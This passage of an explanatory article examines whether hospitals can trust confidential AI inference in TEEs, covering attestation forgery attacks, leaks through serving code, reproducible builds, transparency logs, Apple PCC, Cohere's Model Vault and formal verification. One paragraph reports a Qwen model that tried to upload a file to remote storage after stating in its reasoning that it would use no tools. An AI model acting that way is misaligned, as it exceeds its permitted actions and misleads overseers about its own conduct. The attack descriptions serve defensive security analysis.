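On TDX, the researchers used this gap in two ways. They switched somebody else's protected virtual machine into debug mode, copied its memory in readable form and restored it, leaving the victim's attestation unchanged. They also made their own virtual machine report a trusted machine's measurement, so it passed attestation regardless of what software they had put in it.

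The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) notes that the debug attack worked only in TDX's default mode. The forged measurement also works in TDX's optional mode, which has stronger integrity checks. The stronger mode could protect a record inside a genuine TEE, but it wouldn't stop the hospital from sending the record to a fake one. The researchers could interfere with protected virtual machines on AMD's chips, but they demonstrated the forged attestation only on Intel's.

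The DDRop researchers informed Intel and AMD before publishing. AMD's published scope already excludes this type of attack. AMD cited the same grounds in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* when it declined to release a fix for an earlier physical attack, developed by a group that included three of the same researchers.

Some attacks use only software and need no physical access. *Mior* (2026) and Fabricked, an earlier attack that Tom's Hardware covered, let a malicious cloud host read AMD-protected memory and forge attestations. *SKYFALL* lets privileged host software recover data from AMD's confidential virtual machines. Chip makers can often fix such flaws with updates, but they can't fix flaws in the memory encryption itself this way.

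### Who can reach the machine

The chip makers' position is reasonable if somebody else keeps attackers away from the hardware, and large cloud companies work hard to do so. The Ritual essay says Google's data centres have armed guards, biometric checks, constant surveillance and six layers of physical access control. A stranger with an interposer is very unlikely to reach a server there. Somebody would have to bring the equipment in, fit it to a live machine and get the data out, and several people would probably know about it. The essay cites Dionna Glaze, who worked on Google's confidential computing until 2025, as saying that no sensible cloud company would order its staff to steal from customers, since a single whistleblower could destroy a multi-billion-dollar business.

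This is a good argument about strangers, but a TEE is also supposed to keep out the cloud company, which employs the guards and whose technicians open servers as part of their job. According to De Meulemeester and colleagues, those who could install their device include technicians, contractors, anyone who can tamper with parts in transit, and governments that can force a company to grant access.

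Legal compulsion also weakens Glaze's point about whistleblowers, because a secret order can forbid the company from telling its customers. The essay's example is the national security letter, of which the US government issued more than 11,000 in 2023. The government uses these letters to demand records, so forcing a company to attach hardware to a server would presumably take some other legal power, but the customer might still never find out.

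Glaze thinks confidential computing should aim to make forced disclosure too expensive, not to remove the host from the parties a customer trusts. The Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group that Pattern Labs and Anthropic quote, similarly aims to reduce the platform owner's access until an attack is no longer economically or logically viable. By that standard, the falling price of interposers matters. At $159, the equipment deters nobody, so the main deterrent left is the risk of getting caught. That risk is smaller when the attacker is the service provider, because the provider runs the cameras and keeps the access logs.

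The same problem affects the lab's weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic cite a report by the research organisation RAND, *Securing AI Model Weights*, whose two highest security levels call for TEEs that protect against physical attacks. Intel and AMD do not promise such protection for the server TEEs discussed here, so a lab that wants to meet those levels has to get it elsewhere.

Since TEE.fail, some services have begun to check where a machine is as well as what it runs. Intel has designed a scheme, Platform Ownership Endorsement, in which a hosting company signs a statement that it controls a particular processor. The scheme's software tools were not ready when the Ritual essay appeared. Another project, Proof of Cloud, sends human witnesses to confirm that a machine is where its provider says it is. Either would help a hospital rule out an impostor using a stolen key on a machine elsewhere,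 but neither protects the hospital against the company that holds the machine.

A reader asked whether the Ritual essay's advice amounts to trusting Google, Microsoft and Amazon. The author replied that current TEEs fail when an attacker has physical possession of the machine, and that the big cloud providers close this gap today by keeping the machines in their custody. Chuang and colleagues give similar advice: "Users of TEEs must ensure they trust their cloud."

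TEE.fail and DDRop each require physical access to the server and control of its software. An outside thief would struggle to get both, but the cloud company already has them, so the hospital must still trust it even when every attestation is valid. Attestation shifts part of the hospital's trust to the chip maker, because a flaw in the chip's design or a leak of the maker's signing keys could by itself expose the record.

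## Why the model owner must still be trusted

Suppose the cloud company keeps all of its guarantees, the attestation is genuine, and nobody has tampered with the server or stolen a signing key. The lab's program still reads the patient's record unencrypted inside the TEE.

### What a valid attestation leaves open

The lab could run serving code that logs every prompt, and the hospital's check would still pass as long as the lab had published that code's measurement. Once an hour, the program could encrypt the log with the lab's key and send it from the cloud company's machine to the lab's storage.

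The TEE wouldn't stop the log from leaving. In the reference design by Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the program can communicate only through one predefined channel to the host machine. The program needs that channel to fetch the weights, receive prompts and return answers, so it could send a log the same way, and the cloud company would see only more encrypted traffic. The paper requires the program to do nothing with the data beyond what inference needs, but the hardware doesn't enforce this, so compliance depends on the people who write the program.

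Cohere, which sells a confidential inference service, acknowledges this limit in *Remote Attestation*, part of the service's documentation, where it warns that "whatever runs inside the TEE can see your plaintext."

The lab could leak the record by accident. A bug in the code that reads incoming requests could let an attacker take control of the program inside the TEE. The TEE usually also holds software that the lab didn't write, such as an operating system kernel and machine-learning libraries, and a flaw in any of it could expose the record.

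### Four powers over the serving code

A lab that can't see into the TEE can still decide what happens there, because it writes the serving code, builds it, approves new versions, and decides which software gets the keys. If nobody checks how the lab uses these powers, any one of them is enough to expose the confidential data.

Whoever writes the code decides what happens to a prompt. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe two ways to let others check the source code. The model owner and the cloud company can own the code jointly, so that the cloud company inspects it for its customers. A customer such as a hospital then depends on the cloud company to notice a leak. Alternatively, the code can be open source, so that the hospital can read it or hire someone to check it.

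However, the computer runs a compiled program, not the source code that auditors read, so a lab that does the compiling could add the logging feature after the audit. Pattern Labs and Anthropic therefore consider any one party's control of the build enough to break the assurance for the others. An outsider could also exploit the build. The two organizations cite a 2016 conference talk which showed that the tools for building SGX programs came from the vendor's website over an unencrypted connection, so an attacker on the network could have planted malicious code in them. A reproducible build, which lets others compile the same source and compare the results, addresses the risk from the party that controls the build and part of the risk from outsiders.

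Approval matters because each change to the serving code produces a new measurement, which someone has to tell the hospital's software to accept. If the lab does this, and the software accepts the lab's updates automatically, an audit of the March version does not protect the hospital from a leak that the lab adds in April.

Whoever controls the decryption keys can bypass the other checks. A lab that ran the key server for the hospital's encrypted files could change the policy and release the key to a program that no auditor had seen. An ordinary prompt needs no key server, but a large service runs many TEEs and may let them share a key so that any of them can answer any request. Whoever decides which TEEs may share that key could likewise give an unaudited program access to prompts.

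The lab could give up some of these powers. For example, it could keep writing the code while an independent firm builds it and approves each release.

### Weights and serving code

The lab can let others inspect its serving code without giving away its model. That code can open a network connection or write a file. The weights affect the summary's content, but they are only numbers and can't do either.

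In Pattern Labs and Anthropic's design, the program in the TEE should be a generic loader that works with many models and contains none of the lab's secrets, since anybody who obtained the program could extract them. The lab delivers the weights and architecture separately, in encrypted form. A well-designed loader might not need frequent changes, so an audit of it would stay useful for longer than an audit of software that the lab rewrites every week.

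The architecture doesn't fit this division as well as the weights do. It describes a calculation, so it may reach the loader as a program, and someone has to make sure that the program does nothing besides that calculation.

The weights also become more dangerous if the surrounding software acts on what the model writes. Many models can use tools by writing requests, such as to run a command or open a web page, that the software carries out. Cohere's *Concerning behavior from a popular open-weight AI model*, published in October 2026, describes a test in which one of Alibaba's Qwen3.8 models tried to send a diagnostic file to remote storage in Beijing. Just before that, the model had written in its reasoning that it would use no tools. Cohere sells competing models, and one attempt in its own sandbox doesn't show how often this happens or what caused it. Still, the hospital has reason to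 ask what tools the serving code offers, since a model that only summarises records doesn't need one that can upload files.

### Anthropic's loader design

In its 2025 post, Anthropic sketched how a lab might build such a system for its own model. It described the work as early research and said it was too soon to predict what product, if any, would result.

A request reaches Anthropic encrypted. The API server decrypts it, turns it into tokens, and encrypts it again for the inference server. Most of the inference server's software never handles the readable prompt. The server passes the encrypted data to a small loader, which decrypts it, sends it to the AI chip, and encrypts the result before returning it. The answer goes back to the customer through the API server.

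The loader runs in its own virtual machine and appears to the rest of the inference server as an AI chip. Engineers can therefore keep changing the rest of the server without affecting confidentiality, if the loader works correctly. The loader accepts only programs signed by Anthropic's build server, and Anthropic says this ensures that several engineers have reviewed the code. A security chip measures each stage as the loader's virtual machine starts, and a key server releases the decryption keys only if the measurements match the expected values.

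This would make it much harder for one rogue engineer to read prompts, or for an intruder who had taken over the large, frequently changed part of the inference server. It does little for a hospital worried about Anthropic as a company, because Anthropic's engineers still write and approve the code, and Anthropic still signs it on its own build server and decides through its own key server which machines to trust.

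Publishing the loader's source would not be enough either, because the hospital would also need a way to check the signed programs it loads. The security chip measures the machine as it starts, so the attestation would presumably show that the loader accepts only programs with Anthropic's signature, but not what those programs do. A badly written program might, for example, leave one customer's data in the AI chip's memory and mix it into another customer's answer.

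It would also need to check the API server, which reads the whole prompt and runs most of the logic behind a request. That probably makes the server harder to audit than the loader, which Anthropic can keep small because it does only a few things.

The cloud company keeps more power under this plan than it would with a full TEE. Anthropic wrote that methods for sharing encrypted memory with an AI chip were not yet well established, and that until they were, it would rely on its compute providers to secure the data centre and the hypervisor that isolates the loader. Without hardware encryption of the loader's memory, anyone who controlled the hypervisor could read the prompts there.

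According to the post, Anthropic was exploring arrangements in which other parties validate the trusted code and run their own key servers. If an auditor chosen by the hospital ran the key server for the hospital's data, new software from Anthropic couldn't decrypt that data until the auditor had approved it. If the auditor could also inspect the source and reproduce the build, Anthropic would no longer hold any of the four powers unchecked. The post doesn't say how far this work had progressed.

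### Cohere's encrypted Model Vault

In September 2026, Cohere began selling an encrypted version of Model Vault, its service that gives each customer a dedicated deployment. The new version runs that deployment inside a TEE. *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* (Kerner, 2026) quotes Manoj Govindassamy, Cohere's director of serving inference, who says that nobody, including Cohere and the cloud provider, "can see or access any customer data."

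The service offers some of Cohere's own models and several open ones. According to Cohere's *Supported models*, each runs on a single H100, which rules out the largest models. A hospital could use the service to run gpt-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI published. OpenAI would then be the model owner but would have no part in the service. Cohere would be the model operator and hold the four powers, so the hospital's question about the lab would apply to Cohere instead.

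The hospital must call an encrypted vault through a client program from Cohere, installed either as a separate proxy or as a Python package. This program checks the attestation against a policy that lists the approved measurements, and encrypts each request for the TEE.

Cohere's *Security Model* lists Cohere among the parties that customers do not have to trust. But it also lists things they do have to trust, including the build pipeline, the container images (the packaged software that runs in the vault) and the policy that governs them. Cohere writes the images and the policy, so the two lists are compatible only if somebody other than Cohere can check this software. Cohere says this is possible because the code is open source and reproducibly built.

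It is unclear whether Cohere has published that code since the launch. On launch day, Kerner reported that Cohere was planning to open the full serving stack so that independent auditors could confirm that it doesn't log, export or leak data. Cohere's current documentation says the code is already open source, but the only public repository it names in its account of attestation is Integritee, which it says holds signed policies and approved measurements. These would let the hospital confirm that its vault is running a version Cohere has approved, but the measurements are hashes, so they don't show what that version does with a prompt. Unless the hospital or its auditor can find the serving source, rebuild it and get the same measurements, the hospital should treat Model Vault as a TEE with unchecked code.

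Cohere also decides which versions to approve. On machines with AMD processors, the client program downloads each new policy and installs it after checking its signature, which ties the release to a public log. On machines with Intel processors, Intel's attestation service compares the software with a policy registered there. Cohere describes these checks as independent, which is true of their enforcement, but Intel confirms only that the software matches the approved values, not that the approved software prevents data from leaving. The public log is more useful to the hospital because a bad release would at least leave a record that others could find later.

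The same policy also controls access to the keys. According to Cohere's *Encryption & Key Management*, a machine shares its private key only with other machines that have passed attestation. An outsider can't get the key by running altered software, but if Cohere approved a version that leaks data, machines running it would qualify. Cohere also presents zero data retention as a separate setting, so a hospital shouldn't assume that choosing the encrypted vault determines what the service stores.

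An audit of the vault would also miss the client, a proxy that runs on the hospital's own machine and handles every record before encryption. Cohere's *Calling an Encrypted Vault over the API* advises customers to pin a specific version of the proxy in production, so that updates arrive only when they choose. Cohere can also host the proxy for demonstrations, but it warns that customers who use this option have to trust Cohere with that layer. Hospitals should leave the option off, which is the default.

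Cohere's app shows a green shield beside an encrypted vault, but Cohere's *Verifying Your Deployment* tells customers not to rely on this display as proof, because nothing ties it to their connection. The protection comes from a check that the client program itself runs.

### Who can read the record in each arrangement

The table below covers the case where the lab writes and runs the serving code on a cloud company's machines. In the last two rows, the encryption ends inside the TEE.

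| Arrangement | Who can read the record | Whom the hospital relies on |
|---|---|---|
| No TEE | The lab and the cloud company | The lab and the cloud company |
| TEE, but the encryption ends at the cloud company | The cloud company, and the lab if its code copies the record out | The cloud company and the lab |
| TEE with unchecked code | The lab, if its code copies the record out | The lab, the chip makers, and the cloud company as keeper of the machines |
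| TEE with verified containment | Nobody, as long as the hardware holds and the check was right | The chip makers, the cloud company as keeper of the machines, and whoever checked the code |

If nobody has checked the code running in a TEE, the hospital must trust the lab much as it would if the lab had only promised zero data retention. Kang (2026) points out in *Formally Verified ZDR AI Inference* that customers have no evidence that the software enforces such a promise.

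Even with verified containment, the hospital must still trust someone, but it can choose who checks the code. *OpenPcc* (2026) presents an open-source prototype aimed at this arrangement, combining attestation of the processor and the GPU with an encrypted channel to the client and a tamper-proof log of the software. The team tested it with Llama-3 8B on an Intel processor and an H100, which is evidence that the parts work together for a small model with public weights. A lab with secret weights and a much larger serving system would have more to disclose, and an auditor would have more to read.

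The hospital could also run the lab's model on machines that the hospital controls. In NVIDIA's architecture for this arrangement, the lab sees neither the prompts nor the answers. The hospital no longer needs a cloud company, but the lab's code still reads the record, so the hospital has to keep that code from sending any data back to the lab.

### A worked example of the risk

Some invented numbers can show how much the unchecked code might matter. Suppose that in any one year there is a 1% chance that the cloud company's protection fails and exposes the record, a 3% chance that the lab misuses or mishandles it, and a 2% chance that an outsider exploits a flaw to get it. If the three are independent, the chance that the record escapes all of them is 0.99 × 0.97 × 0.98, or about 94.1%. The chance of exposure is the remainder:

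1 − (0.99 × 0.97 × 0.98) ≈ 5.9%

Suppose somebody checks the lab's code and catches four out of five leaks. The lab's 3% falls to 0.6%, and the total falls to about 3.6%. The table compares this case with two others.

| Case | Cloud company | Lab | Outsider | Chance of exposure in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchecked code | 1% | 3% | 2% | 5.9% |
| Checking misses one leak in five | 1% | 0.6% | 2% | 3.6% |
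| Checking misses nothing | 1% | 0% | 2% | 3.0% |
| Unchecked code, but a much safer cloud company | 0.1% | 3% | 2% | 5.0% |

With these numbers, an imperfect check of the code helps more than making the cloud company ten times safer, because the lab was the largest risk. For a hospital that trusted its lab more than its cloud company, making the cloud company safer would help more. If the lab's chance were 1% and the cloud company's 3%, the same check would reduce the total only from 5.9% to 5.1%.

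Assuming that the three risks are independent has little effect on the first total. No matter how they are related, the chance that at least one occurs is between 3%, the largest of the three, and 6%, their sum. The assumption has more effect on the estimated value of checking. A single bug in the serving code could both write prompts to the lab's logs and give an outsider access. An audit that found the bug would reduce the risks from both the lab and the outsider, so the example may understate the benefit of checking.

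Assuming independence also hides how losses cluster. If a hundred hospitals use the same version of the serving code, each may face a 5.9% chance of exposure, but one flaw could expose all of them in the same week. Years aren't independent either, because a leak that the auditors miss this year will probably still be in the code next year. If years were independent, the chance of at least one exposure over five years would be about 26% with unchecked code and 17% with the imperfect check.

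The example's least realistic assumption is that auditors miss a fixed one in five leaks. That rate might be reasonable for careless mistakes, which occur regardless of where auditors look. But a lab that wanted to copy records could study the audit first and hide the leak where auditors were least likely to find it, so the 0.6% figure is probably too low if the lab is dishonest.

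## Checking what the code does with the data

An audit of the serving code protects the patient's record only if the code that the auditor read is also the code that receives the record. After the audit, somebody compiles the code and publishes a hash of the result, a machine loads the program, and the hospital's software decides whether to connect. Verifiable containment, which the hospital or someone it chooses can check without taking the lab's word, needs a check at each of these points. Where one is missing, the hospital relies on somebody's word instead:

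| Link | What it tells the hospital | Whom the hospital relies on without it |
|---|---|---|
| Readable source code | What the lab's programmers wrote | The lab, or whoever the lab allowed to read the code |
| An audit of every path the data can take | Whether the code saves, copies or sends out the record | The lab's programmers, for both honesty and skill |
| A build that others can check | That the program comes from the audited source | Whoever compiled the program |
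| A published hash | Which program every customer should be getting | Whoever tells the hospital's software what to expect |
| An attestation that matches the hash | That the machine is running that program | The model operator and the cloud company |
| A client that refuses anything else | That the record goes only to that program | Whoever answers at the service's web address |

*A Confidential Computing Transparency Framework for a Comprehensive Trust Chain* (2024) sets out a similar chain and grades services by who does the checking, starting with the company itself. It also points out that the work is costly and has no clear immediate benefit for a company, which may discourage smaller companies.

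### Who may read the source

The lab can share its source code with only the cloud company, an arrangement that Pattern Labs and Anthropic call shared source. Code that leaks data then gets through only if the lab writes it and the cloud company misses or ignores it. The hospital also doesn't have to trust anyone new, since it already trusts the cloud company with the machines.

But the hospital can't tell a careful audit from a careless one. The cloud company has less reason than the hospital to search the code thoroughly or delay a release, because the confidential record isn't its own and the lab is one of its customers.

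If the code is open source, the hospital can choose the auditor or use several, but competitors can also see how the lab serves its models. The lab could limit the damage by sharing the code under a licence that forbids uses other than auditing, or it could adopt a program that an independent project maintains.

### Following the record through the program

An auditor starts where the program decrypts the request and follows every copy until the program erases it. Copies can end up in logs, error reports, temporary files, performance statistics, and the memory dump that a program leaves when it crashes. The auditor also checks administrative routes, because anyone who can reach one may be able to change what the program does.

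Caches are easier to overlook. A language model caches intermediate results for the tokens it has already read, to avoid recomputing them for every new token. If the program reuses that memory carelessly, a patient record from one customer could affect the answer to another customer's request. Kang notes that this can happen even when every memory access is valid, so a tool that looks only for invalid accesses would not find it.

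The small company sol pbc, which runs a model in a TEE for users of its journal app, has disclosed two problems of this kind. According to *confidential processing* (jer and extro, 2026), the model server keeps state from recent prompts in a cache until other prompts push it out or the machine restarts. The company also found, by reading the server's source code, that a second cache, for pictures, doesn't keep different customers' entries apart. The company plans to fix both problems in its next release.

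The serving program is only part of what runs inside the TEE. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend starting from an empty system image and adding only the libraries that the program needs, because every other component adds code to audit. The auditor also has to check the settings, because the same program might log nothing under one configuration and everything under another. The measurement must therefore cover any setting that affects how the program handles the data.

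### Tying the program to the source

Even after a clean audit, the lab could add a leak when it compiles the program. If the cloud company compiled it instead, it could add a line that copies the weights. If any one party controls the build, the others cannot be sure what the program does, so they need a build that all of them can check.

With a reproducible build, the lab publishes both the source code and the compiled program. The hospital's auditor compiles the source separately, and the result should be identical to the lab's program, with the same hash. One auditor who rebuilds the program honestly is enough to expose a mismatch.

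Ordinary builds often fail this test for innocent reasons. A compiler may write the date into the file, or the build may download a library that has changed since the previous build. Whoever designs the build has to specify all such inputs exactly in advance. Pattern Labs and Anthropic list three stages that must be reproducible: compiling the program, putting it into a container image with the files it needs, and packaging that image for the TEE. The build recipe that sol pbc publishes identifies every input by its hash, but nobody outside the company has rebuilt the image yet.

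If the build is not reproducible, an auditor can still compile the source and compare the result with the lab's program, using a tool such as BinDiff, but then has to explain every difference. This is slower and less certain than checking a reproducible build, because a deliberate change could be a few instructions among thousands of harmless differences.

An independent organisation could also build the program and publish it. The hospital would then rely on the builder instead of the lab, which may be better if it trusts the builder more. If the builder makes its build reproducible, the hospital doesn't have to rely on either.

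Cryptography may eventually offer a substitute for rebuilding. *Verifiable Provenance of Software Artifacts with Zero-Knowledge Compilation* (2026) runs an ordinary compiler inside a system that produces a proof that a given compiler turned a given source into a given program. Anyone can check the proof. The method worked on all 252 test programs, which were 52 source files from two cryptographic libraries and 200 randomly generated programs. The checks rejected every attempt to substitute the compiler, the source or the result. All the test programs were much smaller than the software that serves a large model.

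None of these methods reveals a compromised compiler. If every party uses the same one, their rebuilds will all contain the same hidden addition, so they will match.

### What a transparency log adds

A lab that publishes its program's hash on a web page could show the hospital alone a version of the page with the hash of a program that leaks data. The hospital's check would pass, and other customers would notice nothing wrong. A transparency log makes this much harder. It is a public, append-only record of the software versions a service may run.

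Such logs usually store their entries in a Merkle tree. As Google's *Pixel Binary Transparency Technical Details Page* explains, each parent in the tree contains the hash of its children, so the root at the top depends on every entry. For a log with four entries, A to D, and a hash function H, the root is:

root = H( H(H(A), H(B)), H(H(C), H(D)) )

To prove that C is in the log, the operator supplies H(D) and the combined hash of A and B. The hospital's software computes H(C), combines it with these two values and checks that the result equals the root. This inclusion proof stays short as the log grows, with only about 20 hashes needed for a million entries. A consistency proof shows that a newer root still covers all the old entries, so the operator can't delete or rewrite any of them unnoticed.

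The operator could still keep two logs and show each to different customers. Independent witnesses guard against this by signing a new root only if it is consistent with the last one they signed. A customer who accepts only roots signed by the witnesses should see the same log as everyone else.

transparency.dev's *Transparency Logs* lists four checks: that an entry is in the log, that the log only grows, that all users see the same entries, and that the entries themselves are sound. With the first three, nobody has to trust the log's operator. People easily forget the fourth, although "lies can also be recorded in logs." The article compares an uninspected log to a shop's security footage that nobody watches.

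Anyone inspecting the log has to download every entry, because an ordinary log can't prove that a search returned every match. Inspection is easier if the entries contain enough information to test. In the log for USB armory firmware, each entry identifies the source version, the build tools and the hash of the finished program, so anyone can rebuild the firmware and compare the hashes.

If the hospital's client accepts only logged versions, the lab can't secretly serve the hospital different software. Google makes the same argument for a log of its Android apps, where a compromised version "would need to be publicly exposed" before users would trust it. However, the lab could log a version that leaks data and run it only for the hospital's requests. The evidence would be public, but somebody would still have to find and understand it.

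### The client

None of this helps unless the hospital's software checks the attestation before sending the record. sol pbc includes the accepted values in the open-source client that the customer installs, so the company can't change them without visibly releasing a new version to everyone. If a check fails, the client sends nothing, and it can't fall back to a less secure route.

The hospital then relies on whoever writes the client. If the lab supplies it and the hospital lets it update automatically, an update could switch off the check. A client that runs in a web page is even less secure, because the server can send different code on any visit. The hospital can avoid both problems by installing a fixed, audited version.

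The source of the client's list of accepted versions also matters. The journal app doesn't consult an outside log, and sol pbc controls every key that signs its public records. jer and extro list this among the gaps they intend to close.

### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple has built most of this chain for Private Cloud Compute (PCC), which it introduced in 2024 to handle AI requests that are too demanding for an iPhone or Mac. Apple owns the model, runs the service and writes the client, so a user who wants more than Apple's word depends on outside inspection. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes how a request is handled:

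1. Apple publishes the measurements of all PCC software in an append-only transparency log.
2. The user's device asks for servers and receives a small selection of those likely to be free.
3. The device checks each server's certificate and confirms that its attested measurements match a release in the log.
4. The device encrypts the request so that only the servers that passed can decrypt it.
5. A server computes the answer, returns it and deletes the user's data.

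Apple also left out many features that an auditor would otherwise have to check. The servers have no remote shell, which engineers normally use to log in to a machine, and no general-purpose logging. Only logs and metrics that Apple specified in advance can leave the servers. Each restart replaces the key that encrypts a server's data volume, so any data left on the volume becomes unreadable.

Other measures make it difficult to single out one person. A relay run by another company hides the user's network address, and a single-use credential authorises the request without identifying the user, so the part of Apple's system that selects the servers can't identify whose request it is handling. This should also stop Apple from logging a release that leaks data and using it against one chosen user, unless the relay company helps.

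The source code is the weakest part of the chain. Apple publishes every production program in compiled form, but it publishes only some of the source, under a limited-use licence. *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* lists the published parts, which include the code that creates and checks attestations and the code that filters logs. Outsiders can't rebuild the whole system from these parts, so they have to work out what the rest does from the compiled programs. Apple provides a research environment that runs the PCC software on a Mac, and it offers up to $1 million for reports of the most serious flaws.

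Apple promises to publish each program within 90 days of logging it, or when the related software update comes out if that is sooner. Until then, users' devices will accept the release, possibly without any outsider having inspected it.

The accounting firm Ernst & Young audits part of the system. Its latest report, which Apple (2026) has published, covers the process of provisioning the servers and protecting the information in them during the year to April 2026. Apple states that these examinations did not evaluate the integrity of its AI services, so they don't replace an audit of the code.

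Independent inspection has already found a serious flaw in PCC. Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026) describes how a researcher used Apple's research environment to find it in the program that sets up a PCC server as it starts. An attacker who controlled the server's configuration could write files with full privileges and redirect its monitoring data to an outside machine. A function that should have validated part of the configuration was empty in the published source code. Apple awarded the researcher $150,000. The researcher was able to find the flaw because Apple had made the software available for study. It would not have been revealed by a log and an attestation, which only identify the software.

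In June 2026 Apple announced that PCC would also run on Google's servers, with Intel processors and NVIDIA GPUs. According to Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, Apple keeps control of the software, and its devices accept only versions it has approved. Apple also keeps an append-only ledger of the Google hardware in the service. For components that could leak data if compromised, attestation depends on at least two independent vendors, so one stolen signing key should not be enough to pass off a fake server as real.

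InfoQ (2026) reported in July that this version was still a preview and that Apple would update its security guide later in the year. According to ConductAtlas, the revised contents list includes an agent that uses tools and keeps limited information between requests. Auditors will have to follow data through that agent as well.

### Updates

An audit applies to one version. After an update, the hospital needs new source code, a new build, a new log entry and a new accepted measurement. The auditor can save time by reading only what changed, although a small change can make old code behave differently.

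If the hospital waits for an audit before accepting a security fix, it keeps using a version with a known flaw, but accepting the fix immediately may also let in a new leak. In November 2026, sol pbc replaced an image that had two security flaws, one in the operating system's kernel and one in the way the model server loads media. The old image stayed in service while customers updated their clients, and even an up-to-date client could connect to it.

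A hospital could require its auditor's signature on each release and set a date after which its client rejects the previous release. That would work for a program that changes a few times a year but would hardly work for one that changes every week. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's generic loader might change only a few times a year.

### Whether anybody audits

Almost no user will read the source code, rebuild the program or inspect a log, but one competent auditor can protect all users if everyone gets the same logged program. To steal records, a company would have to publish evidence of the theft and hope that nobody looked. That is a good deterrent against deliberate theft, but it does nothing about bugs the company doesn't know about.

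So far, few people check what the code does with the data, and volunteers do most of the checking. In *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference*, Miller (2026) examined services that run open models in TEEs, including NEAR AI, Phala and Venice. Miller found only one professional audit of their software, a 2025 review of the dstack toolkit they depend on, and no bug bounty that covered the services.

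The volunteers' record is mixed. The app company teemoon reviewed dozens of NEAR AI's software images from July onwards and recorded a weakness in August, but missed the steps an attacker used to exploit it in November. Four volunteer reviews, one of them Miller's own, missed a flaw in Venice's encryption. If each review had independently had an even chance of finding the flaw, all four would have missed it only one time in sixteen. But reviewers who read the same code with similar methods tend to miss the same things, so a fifth review of the same kind might not add much.

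A hospital that relies on other people's audits should at least find out who examined the current version of the code, and whether they traced the data through it or only confirmed that the hashes match.

### Proofs in place of audits

Formal verification proves mathematically that a program has a stated property, and a computer checks the proof. The proof covers every execution that fits its model of the program and the machine, whereas a human auditor can easily miss a rare case. In December 2026, Kang presented Confine, a project that applies formal verification to containment in two ways.

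The first system, Verity, is an inference service designed for verification. It runs Qwen3-0.6B, a model with 0.6 billion weights. The proof shows that a successful answer depends only on the current request and the approved model, and that it returns through the encrypted channel of the client that sent the request. This rules out the cache error in which one patient's record affects another customer's answer. Verity also verifies that the service performs the inference correctly.

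The second, Bastion, uses llama2.c, an existing program for running Llama 2 models, without modifying it. The proof shows that the compiled program cannot create, change or delete files and can write output only to one private pipe, a channel to another program. Bastion doesn't show that the answers are correct, but a program can keep a record private even if its answers are wrong.

Bastion's proof holds for any weights that fit the supported layout of Llama-2-7B. The weights are input to the serving program, and a badly written program can go wrong on unusual input. If the proof covered only one set of weights, the lab would need a new proof after every round of training, and whoever checked it might need to see the weights. Because the proof covers all of them, the lab can retrain its model and keep the weights secret, and the hospital still knows that no weights in that layout will make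 the program write the record to a file.

Bastion's proof is about the compiled program, so it also does not rely on the compiler. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) gives the same reason for working on compiled programs. The project it describes produced a computer-checked proof covering everything a Linux process does when it runs one ordinary program, including the standard library code built into that program.

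The proofs depend on several assumptions. The TEE and the client's attestation check must both work, or the record may go to a program that the proof doesn't cover. The proof's model must also match the real processor and operating system. Bastion's guarantee ends at the pipe, so the program at the other end must pass the answer only to the hospital. Even with limits on files and output, an observer could still learn something from the timing of a reply.

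Confine also serves a different purpose from FlashProve, the system in Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026), which lets a provider prove that a particular model produced an answer. Such a proof would expose a company that secretly substituted a cheaper model, but a server could produce a valid proof and still keep a copy of the prompt.

Confine's two programs are much simpler than commercial serving code. llama2.c is a short C program that runs on an ordinary processor and handles one sequence of text at a time. A commercial service processes many customers' requests together, divides each model among several GPUs and changes its software often. The largest models also have hundreds or thousands of times as many weights as Qwen3-0.6B.

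Verifying the GPU code alone would be a large job. Sutter (2026) reports in *A Team of Researchers from Columbia and CertiK Introduce TensorLean* that a new verification system proved 83 of 149 GPU kernels correct and found 38 bugs. Kernels are the small programs that do a model's arithmetic on the GPU. Those proofs cover whether the arithmetic is right, so proving containment would take further work on where each kernel reads and writes. Leip's team is using frontier AI models, with guidance from human experts, so that proofs about compiled programs take less work to produce and reuse.

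## Confining code that the data owner cannot check

A lab may refuse to publish its serving code, or may change it too often for anyone to audit. It can still offer the hospital some protection by running the code in a sandbox, a layer of software that controls what the code can reach. The sandbox runs inside the TEE, and the hospital checks the sandbox instead of the code. The code can then be secret, badly written or even malicious, as long as the sandbox stops it from sending the patient's record anywhere except back to the hospital.

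A TEE alone doesn't stop the program inside it from sending data out. The Bastion proof showed that one particular program can't write to files. A sandbox imposes such limits on any program, so nobody has to prove anything about the program itself.

### One request through a sandbox

The designs differ in their details, but a typical request goes through these steps:

1. The cloud company's machine starts a TEE that contains the sandbox and a small trusted proxy. The hardware measures both.
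2. The sandbox loads the lab's program and weights. The program may still use the network and the disk, because it has not yet seen any patient data.
3. The hospital's software checks the attestation against the measurement of the audited sandbox. It then opens an encrypted connection that ends at the proxy.
4. The sandbox cuts the program off from the network and the disk. The proxy decrypts the record and copies it into the program's memory.
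5. The program runs the model and hands the summary to the proxy.
6. The proxy pads the summary to a standard length, encrypts it for the hospital alone and sends it.
7. The sandbox erases everything the program has stored since the record arrived.

The hospital's check covers the sandbox and the proxy, so the lab can change its program every day without changing the measurement the hospital expects. The sandbox still needs an audit and a reproducible build. It must also enclose every program that reads the record, including the one that turns text into tokens.

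### Ryoan

The arrangement goes back to *Ryoan* (Hunt, Zhu and colleagues, 2016), a system from the University of Texas at Austin. In one of its examples, a customer sends genetic data and a medical history to 23andMe, which passes part of the work to a machine-learning service at Amazon. The customer doesn't want either company to keep the data, and 23andMe doesn't want Amazon or the customer to learn how it turns health records into input for a prediction.

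Each company's program runs in its own SGX enclave, inside a modified version of Google's Native Client sandbox. Ryoan inspects the program's machine instructions as it loads them and rejects any program that could reach memory outside its own area. Once the customer's data arrives, the program can no longer make system calls, which programs normally use to reach the network or the disk. Ryoan gives it a temporary file system in memory instead. Ryoan also labels each company's secrets, and only that company's own programs can remove the label, so Amazon's program can't pass on what it receives from 23andMe.

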